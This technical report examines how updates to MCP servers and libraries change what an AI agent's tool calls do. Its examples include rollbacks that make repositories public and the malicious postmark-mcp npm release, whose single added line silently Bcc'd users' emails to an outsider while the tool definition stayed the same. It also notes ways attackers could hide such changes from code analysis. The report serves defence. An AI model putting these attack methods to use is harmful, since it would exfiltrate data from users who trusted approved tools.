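The researchers varied the update in four ways and held 12 calls, all of which went to the new recipient. In six control runs, where the tool either didn't change or changed compatibly, the call had its original effect. Two stricter setups stopped the call. The test used one host and a tool designed to show the problem, so it doesn't estimate how often approvals go wrong. But it shows that a host may still execute a call based on the old definition even when the server sends the notice MCP recommends.

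The delay can come from the way large services share requests among several copies of a server, rather than from a person. Kim and Kang ran two copies of GitHub's server on the old version and two on the new one, with a program that sent each request to a copy roughly at random. Whenever a name-only call formed from the new definition reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository. The mismatch disappeared when all of a client's requests went to the same copy.

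The next test was a full rollback on Kubernetes, which runs copies of a program and replaces them during an update. A gateway had stored the tool's 1.4.0 definition, and a model used it to form calls that contained only a repository name. While each call was held, Kubernetes replaced all four copies of the server with version 1.3.0, using its default update settings. Every held call then requested a public repository, while calls in the control runs without a rollback requested a private one. The server's address and the tool's name stayed the same, so neither would have alerted the host.

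An attacker who controls the deployment could cause the same switch by removing the 1.4.0 copies while an approval is pending. The code that then runs is a genuine GitHub release, so checking that the publisher's signature is valid would not stop it.

Instructions to the model don't solve the problem. In another test, Kim and Kang used prompts that led the model to write out safe values explicitly. Nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose definition the model had read. Prompting the model to reread the definition didn't make the client request a new tool list in any of eight trials.

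### A label for each call

These cases suggest that a label should apply to a particular call under a particular release. If $E(r,a)$ is the set of effects that release $r$ may have when it receives arguments $a$, then for a call to `create_repository` with only a name,

$$E(1.3.0,\ \text{name only})=\{\text{create},\text{publish}\},$$
$$E(1.4.0,\ \text{name only})=\{\text{create}\}.$$

A single label for the whole tool has to cover every call the tool accepts. Since a caller can always set `private` to false, that label must be "creates data; publishes" under both versions. It would have stayed accurate when the default changed, but the host would ask for approval every time an agent created a private repository. A label for each call avoids those prompts, but it can go out of date more easily because it depends on details such as defaults.

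A host can reduce this dependence by filling in omitted options before it requests approval. The 1.4.0 schema gives the default in machine-readable form, so the host could add `private: true` to a call that gives only a name. Both versions treat the resulting call the same way, and the person approving it can see that the repository will be private. The 1.3.0 schema has no default to copy, so the host would have to ask for a choice or assume the repository will be public.

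This works for only some of the cases, and so does comparing definitions:

| Case | Does the tool definition differ? | Does the server's code differ? | Would an explicit safe value help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Azure | Yes | Yes | Unknown on the older version |
| Reference Git | No | Yes | No such option |
| DBHub | No | Yes | No such option |
| OpenClaw | No | Not necessarily | No such option |

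A digest of the server's code would flag the first four cases if the host can inspect that code. The host must also compare digests immediately before execution, because a check made when the model forms the call would miss a rollback that happens between then and execution.

If the release has changed by then, the simplest safe response is to cancel the pending call, let the model read the current definition and request approval again. This also cancels calls that the change doesn't affect, such as one with `private: true`. Kim and Kang propose keeping those calls by analyzing what each release would do with the exact arguments, as a later section describes.

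## The postmark-mcp release: new behavior in a package update

The newer Git and DBHub releases in Kim and Kang's tests removed a harmful behavior without changing the tool's definition. In September 2025, an update to the npm package `postmark-mcp` added a harmful behavior, also without changing the tool's definition. The package let agents send email through Postmark, ActiveCampaign's email delivery service. From version 1.0.16 on, it also sent hidden copies of messages to an outsider.

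### Two days of clean releases

Postmark wrote an MCP server and put the code on GitHub. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, someone else copied that code and published it on npm under the same name. The dates below come mainly from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025).

- **September 15:** An npm account called phanpak published version 1.0.0. More versions followed quickly, and Koi found nothing wrong with any of them up to 1.0.15.
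- **September 17:** Version 1.0.16 added the hidden copy, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Version 1.0.18, the last one Snyk noted, came out the same day.
- **By September 25:** The package had disappeared from npm. Koi had asked the developer for an explanation, and the developer deleted the package without replying.
- **September 26:** A public database of malicious packages added an entry, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists the package as malicious from 1.0.16.

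Koi warns that a tool can behave well for months before it becomes malicious. postmark-mcp behaved well for only about two days, so users can't have relied on a long record. They more likely trusted the name, and the code worked because Postmark had written it.

Postmark states that it had no involvement with the package and hadn't published its own server on npm before the incident. The copied file still credited the genuine server's developer, so an author line is poor evidence of who published a package. A package's name is also weak evidence. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Many of these may be legitimate independent projects, but a user can't tell that from the name.

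### One added line

The `sendEmail` tool builds a message from the call's arguments and passes it to Postmark. The new line put a fixed outside address in the message's Bcc field, so the address received a copy of the email, including any attachments. The code that Snyk published for 1.0.18 doesn't add this copy in the package's second sending tool, `sendEmailWithTemplate`, so reports that the server copied every email slightly overstate the theft.

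Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so the input schema was the same and a digest of the tool definition would have matched. The server also reported its version to clients as 1.0.0, regardless of the npm release. After each call, it returned the message ID, recipient and subject, but nothing about the copy.

A host that asked for approval before every email would not have revealed the theft either. Its dialog could have shown only the arguments the model supplied, which didn't include the extra address, so a person could have read the whole dialog and still approved an email that was also sent to that address.

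### Measured downloads and estimated theft

The Hacker News put total downloads at 1,643, and Koi reported 1,500 a week. The two figures are compatible because the package was on npm for ten days at most. Neither figure separates downloads of the clean versions from downloads of the malicious ones. Downloads aren't a count of users either, since one person may download a package several times and another may never run it. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security record for version 1.0.18, lists no dependent packages, so the package probably spread only through direct installation.

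Koi estimated the harm at 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave 300 organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a "guestimate", and only the download figure is a measurement. The calculation also treats every active download as a separate organization.

The code shows what the server did with each message, but neither Koi nor Snyk reports how many messages it copied or names an affected organization. Postmark could probably count the copies because its own service delivered them, but its statement gives no figure.

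### How the release reached users

Many users start a local MCP server with `npx`, a program that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes running the latest version as common practice, and notes that users who did so began leaking email without knowing it. For someone who had set up the server before September 17 with the command `npx postmark-mcp@latest`, the update would have worked like this:

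1. The host starts the server, and npx downloads a clean release. An analyst reads the code and labels `sendEmail`.
2. The attacker publishes 1.0.16.
3. The next time the host starts the server, npx downloads and runs the new release. The launch command hasn't changed, so even Cursor's stricter rule wouldn't trigger a new prompt.
4. The client requests the tool list and receives the same definition as before.
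5. The agent sends an email, and Postmark delivers a copy to the attacker.

Without `@latest`, the version that runs depends on the machine. jeff-an (2024) complained that npx behaved differently on different computers, and an npm contributor replied that npx first looks for a matching version in the current project. The Python equivalent, uvx, reuses its first download until something refreshes it, according to its developer, Astral. Docker does much the same with GitHub's server. Under that rule, a user who started on September 16 could have kept a clean copy while a colleague who started on September 18 got the malicious one.

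A user can avoid this by naming an exact version, as in `npx postmark-mcp@1.0.15`. npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number, so the server's own code will stay the same. The five outside libraries it depends on can still change, because the package lists each one with a version range, such as `^4.0.5`, which accepts any later release below 5.0.0.

A *lockfile* closes that gap by recording the exact version and a digest of every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies. But Copes explains in *The npx Node Package Runner* that npx doesn't add the package to the project's dependencies. The lockfile therefore doesn't cover a server that npx downloads separately, unless the programmer first installs that server as part of the project.

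| Setup | Existing user with 1.0.15 | New user on September 20 |
|---|---|---|
| `@latest` | Gets the malicious release at the next start | Gets the malicious release |
| Name without a version | May keep the old copy or get the new one | Gets the malicious release |
| Exact version | Keeps the clean server, though its libraries can change on a fresh install | Pins the malicious release, unless the user picks an older one |
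| Lockfile | Keeps the clean server and the same libraries until someone updates the file | Locks the malicious release |
| Label stored with the package's digest | Label becomes stale when the new release arrives | Label is only as good as the first analysis |

Every method in the table that protects existing users works by preserving an earlier state. A new user has no earlier state to preserve, and a pin may then prolong the harm. Koi points out that deleting a package from npm doesn't remove installed copies, so a pinned copy of 1.0.18 could keep leaking a user's email after the deletion.

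A pin does not help if the user has the wrong package from the start. OSV's *MAL-2026-5485* (2026) describes a package, `mcp-server-supabase`, whose publisher chose the name to catch launches meant for the official server of the database company Supabase. When installed, the package sent details of the user's computer to an outside address.

The digest also has to come from the package that users download. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes a case in the Go programming language where an attacker published an imitation of a popular database library. Once Go's download mirror had stored the malicious version, the attacker changed the public repository so that the same version tag pointed to clean code. Anyone who then labeled the library from its repository would have read harmless code, while the mirror kept delivering the malicious version for years.

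### Why a pin also delays security fixes

Pinning a package to one version blocks good updates as well as bad ones. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two flaws in the reference Git server that the server's developers fixed in release 2025.12.17. One is the unchecked argument that Kim and Kang tested. The other let calls reach repositories outside the one the operator had chosen. A host pinned to 2025.11.25 would keep both flaws, while a host that always ran the latest release would get the fixes the next time it started. With `postmark-mcp`, a pin to an earlier release would have kept the new behavior out, while always running the latest release would have let it in.

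Waiting a fixed time before installing a release is a compromise. To avoid repeated downloads, Willison sets a cut-off date for uvx, which then installs the newest release available on that date. A cut-off that always stayed 14 days in the past would also work as a waiting period. The same rule on npm would have kept out `postmark-mcp` entirely, since the package was available for less than 14 days.

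The waiting period works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. Linux distributions already rely on such review to some extent. In interviews for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), some maintainers described their slow, staged releases as a strength because the delay leaves time for review.

A 14-day wait would also have left the Git flaws open for that long. A host could make an exception for releases that fix a published vulnerability, but it should still analyze them first, because an attacker can call any release a security fix. It is unclear whether an automated analysis would have noticed the line in 1.0.16.

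### How Capslock compares releases

Google (2023) introduced Capslock, a tool that reports which privileged operations a Go package can reach, including through its dependencies. These operations, which Google calls *capabilities*, include using the network, accessing files and running other programs. One intended use is to watch for new capabilities when a package or dependency changes version.

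Capslock works on source code, without running it:

1. It starts from a list that assigns capabilities to Go's standard library. Google assigns them to whole packages first and then makes exceptions for single functions. Most of the `os` package counts as general operating-system access, for instance, but the function that changes a file's owner counts as file access.
2. It builds a *call graph*, a map of which functions may call which others, across the package and its dependencies. Some calls can lead to different functions depending on the type of a value. For these, Capslock uses a method called Variable Type Analysis to estimate which types could occur.
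3. It follows the graph to the functions on the list and reports each capability it reaches, with an example of the path.

Google's *Examples* applies this to code from an attempted attack in 2022. The code read the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords, sent them to a server and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock reported eight capabilities, including network access and the ability to run programs, which is a lot for one short function.

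Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) lists the capabilities added between two revisions of a project. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, stores the first result and stops the build when a later one contains a new capability. In capcheck's sample report, a program gains the ability to run other programs. The path leads from image-upload code to an outside library's resize function, which now starts a separate program. A developer can see which dependency is responsible and decide whether to accept the change.

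A result like this would be a good trigger for a host that stores labels to re-analyze the tool. An invoice tool that gained the ability to run any program on the machine would need a new label, regardless of its definition.

### False alarms and blind spots

Capslock treats every branch of a function as if it might run. If a function reads a file only when an option is true, every caller appears to have file access, even one that always sets the option to false. Capslock may also follow calls to types that never occur in practice.

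Google's *Caveats* explains that Capslock can't analyze code written in C or determine what an outside program will do. Capslock reports each of these as its own capability, so the user gets a warning. It gives no warning about certain errors in concurrent programs, which can produce any behavior, or about ordinary logic errors, which can make a function do the wrong thing with the capabilities it is supposed to have.

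To measure how well comparisons work, the researchers in the Linux study took five successive versions of each of ten Go projects and inserted malware into the middle version. This gave 40 comparisons between neighboring versions, ten of which added malware. Capslock flagged six of those ten, but it also flagged 12 of the 30 comparisons that added none. It produced 853 distinct alerts with a precision of 0.09, so a reviewer would have to read about 11 alerts to find a relevant one. Ten projects with artificial malware can't give a reliable error rate for real updates, but a host that asked its users about every alert would clearly ask too often.

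The capcheck documentation suggests reducing the noise by ignoring common capabilities. Its sample configuration ignores network and file access, which an analyst would need to know about for most consequence labels.

Capslock's categories are also broad. File access covers reading, writing and deleting, so a new release could start deleting files that earlier releases only read, and Capslock could show no new capability.

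Cesarano and colleagues tested how much finer categories help. Their tool, GoLeash, monitors a program as it runs, traces each operation to the package responsible and flags anything that package didn't do during a training run. They made 653 variants of five Go programs, each with code that steals configuration data inserted into one package. A single list of permitted operations for the whole program caught none of the variants, because each program already performed every operation the malicious code needed. Separate lists for each package caught between 97.6% and 100%, depending on the program.

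For packages that ran, Capslock's detection rate for this attack averaged about 65 percentage points below GoLeash's. The researchers attribute the gap to Capslock's broader categories and to calls it couldn't trace. But Capslock also detected malicious code in packages that never ran during the test, which GoLeash could not observe.

Cesarano and colleagues acknowledge that, even with separate lists, malicious code in a package that already sends data over the network can send more data the same way without triggering an alert.

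### What a comparison would have found in postmark-mcp

The line added to `postmark-mcp` is an example of that gap. Capslock couldn't have analyzed this package, which is written in JavaScript, because it only has versions for Go, Rust and Java. But the published code is short enough that we can work out what a similar tool would have reported.

| What the analysis records | 1.0.15 | 1.0.18 | Does the comparison show a change? |
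|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capabilities | Network, environment variables | The same | No |
| Function that sends the message | Postmark's `sendEmail` | The same | No |
| Computers the server contacts | Postmark, and any site that hosts an attachment | The same | No |
| Who receives the email | The address in `to` | The address in `to`, and a fixed outside address | Yes |

The third row is the least obvious. Cesarano and colleagues suggest that a finer check could inspect network destinations, which would catch code that sends stolen data straight to an attacker. It would have missed this case because the user's machine contacted only Postmark, as it always had, and Postmark delivered the copy. Snyk recommends a firewall rule against the attacker's domain, among other precautions, but for the same reason that rule wouldn't have stopped copies sent this way.

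If $R(r,a)$ is the set of people who receive an email when release $r$ handles arguments $a$, then

$$R(1.0.15,a)=\{a_{\text{to}}\},\qquad R(1.0.18,a)=\{a_{\text{to}},x\},$$

where $x$ is the address written into the code. To find $x$, an analysis has to know that Postmark treats the Bcc field as a list of recipients, and then trace where each value in that field comes from. An address from the call's arguments is one the user could have approved. One from the operator's settings might be a company archive. A new address fixed in the code needs an explanation, and in this case the analysis would have had only one to report.

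The consequence label needs the same level of detail. "Sends data" was true of `sendEmail` before and after the change, so that label would have given a host no reason to change the approval tier. "Sends the email to the addresses in `to` and to nobody else" became false with 1.0.16. Similarly, a label for a payment tool would need to specify who gets the money, and a label for a file-sharing tool would need to specify who gains access. A later section describes a way to record such effects for each call.

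More detailed labels take more work and go out of date more often. Postmark has since released an official npm package, which has grown from four tools to 24. One of the new tools creates webhooks, which send data to a web address when something happens to an email. Operators can restrict these webhooks to approved domains, so a label that names recipients would have to reflect that setting.

An attacker who expected this kind of analysis could also hide the address better, for instance by having the server download it from a website while running. Or the attacker could put the extra line in one of the libraries the server depends on. The server's own code would then pass the comparison, and because the package accepts a range of library versions, the change could arrive without a new release of the server. Postmark now pins its official server's three remaining dependencies to exact versions.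 Most projects accept new library releases more freely, and the next section covers how often those releases change behavior.

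## Software libraries: how often a new release changes behavior

Software researchers have spent years measuring how often new library releases contain *breaking changes*, which make an existing program fail or misbehave after an update. A host can't use their rates directly because the researchers studied broken programs rather than wrong labels.

Some breaking changes alter a function's *signature*, meaning its name, the arguments it accepts or the type of value it returns. A compiler can detect most of these, much as a comparison of tool schemas detects a new field. Other breaking changes keep the signature but change what the function does. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives an example from lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3.10.1, `_.sample()` returned three random items when a program requested three. Version 4.17.21 ignores the requested number and returns one. JavaScript doesn't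 check how many arguments a call passes, so a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls kept running but stored an empty list of places to go.

### Signature changes in Java

Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, compared successive releases of about 22,000 Java libraries from a July 2011 copy of Maven Central, a large public collection. About a third of releases contained at least one breaking change, which the researchers defined as a change that might stop a program compiled against the old release from linking to the new one. Their check doesn't detect changes in behavior, so they warned that "the actual situation may be worse, but not better".

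*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with data up to 2018. It used a more accurate detector, left out libraries that no outside project used, and ignored changes to functions marked as experimental. It covered 119,879 upgrades from one release to the next.

| Type of release | Broke a signature, original study | Broke a signature, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 61.8% |
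| Minor | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 20.1% |

In the original study's figures, a major release was no more likely to break something than a minor one, so users could learn very little from the version number. Ochoa and colleagues found a clear difference between the two in their replication, and rejected the earlier conclusion that developers disregard semantic versioning.

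The method accounts for part of this. When Ochoa and colleagues applied it to the 2011 data, the rate for major releases doubled to 72.7%, while the rate for minor and patch releases together was 30.5%, close to the original. That combined rate fell to 20.1% with the added years and libraries, and by 2018 it was 16.0%.

Ochoa and colleagues also report that 83.4% of upgrades comply with semantic versioning. This figure overstates how safe upgrades are, because it includes major releases and releases numbered below 1.0, which the convention allows to break anything. The 20.1% figure is more useful for a tool that installs minor and patch releases automatically.

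### Rust, Go and versions below 1.0

Recent figures for Rust are in the same range. In *CratesBump*, Hassnain (2026) sampled 450 pairs of successive releases, each from a different Rust package, and ran an automatic checker on them. The checker could compare 305 pairs, and Hassnain read the code behind all 31 of its warnings about minor and patch releases. At least 14.9% of minor releases and 8.7% of patch releases broke the package's public interface. Because the sample had only about 100 releases of each type, the true rate could be from 9.2% to 23.1% for minor releases and from 4.7% to 15.8% for patch releases.

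An earlier study of the 1,000 most-downloaded Rust packages found a breakage rate of only 3.2%. That study checked every release of those packages and confirmed each break with code that failed, but Hassnain hasn't tested which of these differences accounts for the lower rate. For Go, Hassnain cites a rate of 28.6% for minor and patch releases together.

Semantic versioning doesn't guarantee compatibility between versions below 1.0. Cargo, Rust's package manager, treats the first nonzero number as the major version, so a move from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 may break existing programs, but a move to 0.4.6 should not. npm's `^` ranges follow the same rule. In Hassnain's full dataset of two million release pairs, 82.3% led to a version below 1.0. A host that treats 0.5.0 as an ordinary minor release would misinterpret most of the version changes that Rust developers use to warn of breakage.

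Version ranges keep most declared breaks out. Hassnain checked 1.2 million links between packages and found that only 2.2% would have automatically accepted a release like 0.5.0. Most updates that install automatically are therefore ones a maintainer has declared compatible.

### npm: breaks that reach other programs

In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) counted only changes that made another package's installation or tests fail, because a breaking change harms nobody if no program uses the changed function. They picked 384 npm packages at random and rebuilt their past releases with the library versions that npm would have chosen at the time. They ran the tests for 3,230 releases in which a dependency had changed, and examined all 1,276 failures by hand.

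A library update had broken 11.7% of the packages at least once. Of the 64 cases, about 44% came from minor releases and the same share from patch releases. The most common cause was a changed feature, such as a new default value. Defaults deserve particular attention from label writers, as GitHub's `private` option showed. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, cites a count of 93 breaking changes to default arguments in three popular Python data-science libraries.

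In 57.8% of Venturini's cases, the package used the library at fault only through another library. Some breaks also depend on a combination of versions. In November 2015, the library ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one function returned, and nothing failed. Almost three years later, a different library began to reject objects of that type, and installations that combined the two stopped working. An analyst who examined each release separately could easily have approved both.

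### Ways to detect a behavioral change

The most obvious way to detect behavioral changes in a library is to run its own tests. Mostafa and colleagues ran the tests from older releases of Java libraries against newer ones. A test that used to pass and now fails suggests a behavioral change. Ochoa and colleagues report that Mostafa's team found incompatible behavior in 76.5% of the releases they studied.

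Tests find only the changes they check for. In another part of Mostafa's work, existing tests could detect 13 of 126 behavioral breaks that had caused trouble in real software. *A study on behavioral backward incompatibility bugs in Java software libraries* examined 126 bug reports and found that developers of the affected programs, rather than of the library, made 67% of the fixes, which suggests that the library often kept its new behavior.

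Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?*, tried to find behavioral changes without running anything. Their program, Sembid, compares the compiled code of two releases:

1. It takes each public function whose signature is unchanged, follows its calls up to 15 levels deep and groups together the functions whose code has changed.
2. It works backward from each group's output, meaning returned values, stored fields and errors, to the calculations and conditions that produce it.
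3. It turns the old and new versions into graphs and scores how much they differ. Changes that look like bug fixes or added features count for less.
4. If the score is high enough, it checks whether an existing call could trigger the change and whether the change can reach the public function's own output.

Zhang and colleagues checked the results of their tool, Sembid, by hand for 3,846 functions in four patch releases. Sembid found 72 of the 78 behavioral breaks and raised 20 false alarms, while the libraries' own tests found 16 of the breaks. They then ran Sembid on 546 pairs of releases from 21 popular Java libraries. Behavior broke in 1.10% of functions per patch release and 4.06% per minor release, while signatures broke in 0.38% and 1.04%. A check that compares only signatures would therefore miss most of the breaks.

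The 2025 paper *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* is more pessimistic, holding that nobody can reliably detect behavioral changes by analyzing code without running it. Sembid's results look better than that, but they apply only to output returned to the calling program. Sembid is designed to ignore log messages, written files and other output that Zhang and colleagues call secondary. This exclusion caused 14 of its 30 misses in a separate test.

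Sembid may miss changes that matter for consequence labels. Suppose a storage library's copy function starts to delete the original after a successful copy but still returns the same value. Sembid might discount this change as an added feature in step 3 and, if not, would probably miss it in step 4.

Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, detected behavior changes by running the tests of programs that use the libraries. They took 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed and updated out-of-date dependencies to the latest stable release. The compiler caught the signature problems, so they could attribute the remaining failures to behavior. Of 30,548 updates, 2.30% made tests fail because of changed behavior. They then stepped through the intermediate releases and traced 48.35% of the behavioral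 breaks to minor releases and 18.27% to patches.

Each of these failures is an effect on a real program, but the method misses many other effects. The researchers excluded 43.25% of the projects they considered because those projects had no tests. Tests in the remaining projects may not exercise every library function the projects use. A test can also pass when a function has a new side effect. For example, if the line that copied emails to an outsider in `postmark-mcp` had been in a library instead, a test that checked only the returned message ID would still have passed.

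### Why the rates disagree

Published rates range from about 1% to more than 75%. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count, and rates can vary widely even within a single study.

| Study | One way to count | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Java | About 1.5% of functions broke in a patch release | 33.83% of patch releases contained at least one break |
| Ochoa and colleagues, Java | 22.0% of all releases broke a signature | 7.9% of dependent programs would break at the next release |
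| Venturini and colleagues, npm | 2.6% of libraries caused a break | 11.7% of packages suffered one |
| *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (2023) | 3.1% of breaking changes affected code that programs used | 33.3% of programs were affected |

A release counts as broken if any of its functions breaks, so the rate for releases is much higher than the rate for functions. The releases that Zhang and colleagues compared had about 3,000 functions on average. The breaks must be concentrated in a minority of releases, because only a third of patch releases contained one, and almost all would have if breaks were spread evenly.

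The rate can be higher or lower when it counts broken dependent programs instead of broken releases. Most programs use a small part of each library, which is why Ochoa and colleagues found fewer broken programs than broken releases. But a program that uses many libraries has many chances to be affected, and the Go study gives this as the reason that such a small number of changes affected a third of programs.

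Updates that span more releases also tend to break dependent programs more often. *An extended study of syntactic breaking changes in the wild* (Jayasuriya, Ou and colleagues, 2025), as Chen and colleagues summarize it, found that signature changes broke dependent programs in 4.35% of updates to the next release and 11.58% of updates to the latest one. A host that skips several releases and then catches up should expect more changes at once.

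### What the rates mean for labels

None of these percentages is a rate of label drift, and most behavioral changes probably leave a label correct. When `_.sample()` returned one coffee shop instead of three, it still only read data. Chen and colleagues report how Mostafa's team classified 296 behavioral incompatibilities in Java libraries:

| What changed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The returned value | 162 | 54.7% |
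| The errors that the function raises | 105 | 35.5% |
| Stored state or side effects | 29 | 9.8% |

The last row comes closest to measuring side effects directly, but it combines actions such as writing a file with changes to objects in the program's own memory, which may never affect anything outside the program. None of the studies separately counts how often a new release starts or stops writing, deleting or sending data.

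Multiplying the share of functions that change behavior in a patch release (1.10%) by the share of behavioral changes that involve state or side effects (9.8%) does not give a reliable estimate. The product is about one function in 1,000, but the percentages come from different samples. It could be much too low for side effects, because Sembid ignores written files and the 1.10% therefore leaves out some of the changes that matter. It could also be too high for labels, since it includes changes in memory.

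Changes in the other two rows can also make a label wrong. Suppose the storage library behind `archive_invoice` used to raise an error when a program tried to copy a file into a public folder. A new release logs a warning instead and makes the copy. A researcher would classify this as a change in errors, but the tool can now publish invoices. Whether a library change affects a label depends on how the tool uses the function, so nobody can calculate the rate of label drift from library releases alone.

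### Version numbers as triggers

Semantic versioning describes a patch release as one that fixes incorrect behavior, so a maintainer who follows the rules can still change what a function does in a patch. The maintainers in the `archive_invoice` example thought duplicate files were a bug, so they could have released the overwriting as a patch in good faith. The GitHub, Azure, Git and DBHub servers and `postmark-mcp` all changed what a call could do without a major release.

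Version numbers are still useful for deciding what to re-analyze first, but they don't justify skipping patches. In the replication by Ochoa and colleagues, 5.0% of dependent programs would have broken after a patch release, 7.8% after a minor release, 11.7% after a major one and 16.8% after a release below 1.0. The order is as expected, but the rate for major releases is little more than twice the rate for patches.

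| Change in a library's version | What it justifies | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A later place in the queue | Keeping the label without a check |
| Minor | An earlier place, with attention to new options and defaults | Assuming that existing calls have the same effects |
| Major, or 0.4 to 0.5 | A check before the tool runs automatically again | Concluding that the label is wrong |
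| None | Nothing by itself; a matching digest shows that this library's code is the same | Assuming that the tool's other libraries are the same |

The trigger should therefore be any change in the set of installed libraries, including indirect ones. A host can read the full set from a lockfile. This will produce many triggers. Venturini and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which half of the npm packages that used other packages had at least 22 indirect dependencies, and a quarter had at least 95.

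A host can reduce the work by checking whether the tool's code can reach any of the functions that changed. This should rule out many updates, since Chen and colleagues cite a finding that other libraries never use 87% of the public functions in an average Maven library. If the tool can reach a changed function, or the host can't trace the calls, the host should infer the label again, whatever the version number. Untraceable calls are common in languages such as JavaScript that let a program choose a function while it runs.

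## Hosted web APIs: changes the tool's owner does not control

Many agent tools do little more than send the model's arguments in a request to a *web API*, a set of operations that a company offers over the internet, and return the reply. The company's servers do most of the work, so a call's effects can change even if the tool's definition, code and libraries stay the same. A lockfile can't prevent this, because it fixes only the versions of packages that the host installs.

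Some companies reduce the problem with *dated API versions*. A client names a version's date in its request, and the company processes the request under that version's rules. Stripe (a payments company) and GitHub do this.

### How a client pins a date

A client pins a version of Stripe's API by sending a `Stripe-Version` header, such as `2026-10-28.endive`, with each request. If the header is missing, Stripe uses the customer account's default version, according to Stripe's *Versioning*. Someone with access to the account can change that default in the dashboard. Two businesses could therefore run the same tool and get different effects, and either could change those effects through a setting that isn't visible to the host. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* advises developers to set the version in their code instead.

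Stripe's own libraries usually pin the API version for their users. Recent releases of the Node library send the API version that was current when Stripe published the release, while release 11 and earlier use the account's default. Updating the library can therefore change the API version. Release 21.0.0 moved it to a version from March 25, 2026 that has breaking changes, according to the library's release history. In this case, a lockfile that pins a recent release of the library also pins the API version, unless the tool's code overrides it.

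Requests to GitHub's API select a version with the `X-GitHub-Api-Version` header. GitHub's *API Versions* lists two supported versions, 2022-11-28 and 2026-03-10, and a request without the header gets the older one.

Stripe's two guides give no date on which old versions stop working. GitHub supports each version for at least 24 months after the next one comes out, and it will end support for version 2022-11-28 on March 10, 2028. After that, a request that names it will fail with the error "410 Gone". A request that names no version will move to the next oldest one, and GitHub warns that the request's behavior may change. The error is better for anyone who relies on a label, because somebody will investigate a client that stops working but may not notice one that keeps running under new rules.

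### What each company counts as breaking

Both companies reserve new major or dated versions for changes that might break existing programs. GitHub's examples include removing an operation, renaming a parameter, making an optional parameter required and changing the authorization a call needs. GitHub makes additive changes, which shouldn't break anything, available in every supported version. Its examples include new operations, new optional parameters and new permitted values.

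Developers commonly raise the API version only for breaking changes and put other changes straight into the latest existing version. All 17 practitioners interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) did this.

Neither of GitHub's lists mentions a changed default or a new side effect. GitHub might well treat either as breaking, since its general definition covers any change that could break an integration. But a host can't count on GitHub to hold such a change for a new dated API version.

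Stripe's practice is easier to check because its *Changelog* marks every entry as breaking or non-breaking. Since September 2024, Stripe has published a new version most months. Apart from previews, breaking changes come only twice a year, in the first version of each major release. The first version of the September 2026 release has 67 entries, 28 of them breaking. Stripe has marked several changes to defaults as breaking, including a change to how it captures a payment when the caller doesn't specify a method.

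### What reaches a pinned client anyway

GitHub's additive changes matter if a tool forwards whatever arguments it receives. Suppose GitHub added an optional parameter that works like `purge` in the invoice example. A model could immediately use it through such a tool, even though the pinned API version hadn't changed. A tool that accepts only a fixed list of arguments would block the new parameter.

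GitHub also allows itself exceptions. It may change an existing version to fix a serious security or reliability problem, sometimes without notice, and it may withdraw little-used features outside the normal schedule. These exceptions are reasonable, but they mean a label tied to a date can still become inaccurate.

Dated versions also protect clients only if the company releases a new one when it makes a breaking change. When GitHub introduced versions, it promised in *To infinity and beyond* (2022) to release one with breaking changes "in the next few months", but the next version came more than three years later. In *GitHub should resume REST API versioning to prevent breaking changes for integrators*, posted on GitHub's community forum, a developer complained about a change made without a new version. The API no longer matched its published specification, and programs that relied on the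 specification failed in ways that were hard to diagnose. A rollback fixed the immediate problem.

Stripe reports things like a successful payment by sending *events* to addresses the customer has chosen. The format of these events follows a separate version setting from the one for requests, and one kind, called thin events, has no version. Pinning the version of requests therefore doesn't control the format of the events Stripe sends later.

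Sometimes another company chooses which version of an API a tool uses. Spreedly connects merchants to payment providers, including Stripe. According to Spreedly's *Update Stripe Payment Intent Version to Dahlia*, its integration will use Stripe's version of February 24, 2025 by default until January 21, 2027, when the default will change to a version from April 2026. Customers can test the newer version before then. Three major Stripe releases began between the two versions, and Stripe describes the first as having "a significant number of breaking changes". A tool built on Spreedly could therefore be affected by 14 months of changes in one day, even if the tool itself is not updated.

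### Calls that changed their effects

The changed default in GitHub's MCP server was in the server's code, not in GitHub's API. Stripe's changelog covers more than a decade and includes several changes to what an existing API call does. The labels below are based on Stripe's short descriptions of each change.

| Call | API version | Label before | Label after | Stripe's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
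| Cancel a paid order | 2016-02-23 | Changes data | Changes data; refunds the payment | Breaking |
| Deactivate a product | 2016-06-15 | Deactivates the product and its SKUs (the individual items for sale) | Deactivates the product only | Breaking |
| Create a one-off invoice with default settings | 2018-11-08 | Creates an invoice; collects payment | Creates a draft invoice | Breaking |
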